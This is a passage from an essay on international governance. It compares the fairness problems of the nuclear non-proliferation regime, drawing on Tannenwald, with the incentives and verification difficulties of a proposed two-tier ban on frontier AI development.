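In *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (*Ethics & International Affairs*), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that unequal rules can be legitimate if the inequality has a principled basis and is temporary. The basis of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a bargain in which most states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. The inequality could last a long time, but it had to end eventually. States without the weapons now suspect that the arrangement is permanent, and Tannenwald thinks this suspicion is the core of the problem.

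Complaints about the nuclear non-proliferation regime concern its procedures as well as how it distributes security. States without nuclear weapons have to admit inspectors to all their nuclear facilities, while the five nuclear powers accept inspections voluntarily and at only a few sites. The IAEA monitors proliferation, but no comparable body monitors disarmament. Some states are protected by their own nuclear weapons or by an ally, while the rest have to rely on international law.

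Exceptions to the nuclear rules have done particular damage. India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and openly tested nuclear weapons, yet the United States agreed to sell it civilian nuclear technology. South Korea, a US ally and treaty member, could not get American consent to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, although Japan could do both. A state comparing these cases may conclude that friendship with the leading power matters more than obeying the rules. The builders in a two-tier AI regime would invite the same conclusion if they exempted their friends from a ban they had justified on safety grounds.

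Sceptics such as Ford reply that states make decisions about nuclear weapons for security reasons and use talk of fairness as a cover. Tannenwald answers that states with no interest in getting the bomb make the same complaints. They have also refused stronger inspections and other new obligations because they thought these measures unfair rather than ineffective. Tannenwald accepts that security and commercial interests explain some of this reluctance. The treaty had also already survived more than four decades of complaints. The evidence suggests that an unfair regime can last but gets less help from the states it restricts. That could matter a good deal for frontier AI, because limits that weaken as algorithms improve will need more and more inspection.

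A two-tier AI regime has no obvious equivalent of the promise to disarm. The builders could promise to lift the ban once developers know how to build frontier systems safely, but someone would have to decide when they did. Finke considers asking a council of experts to make a similar decision about an equal limit on compute, and sees several difficulties. The signatories might weigh the risks differently from the council, a test precise enough to verify may not measure the real danger, and companies would try to satisfy the wording of any test rather than its purpose. Others might spend money to keep the limit in place after it had stopped being useful. In a two-tier regime, the builders would have a motive to prolong the ban, since every year of delay would preserve their lead. Under an equal limit, they would be restricted too, so they would have a strong reason to find out how to end it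 safely.
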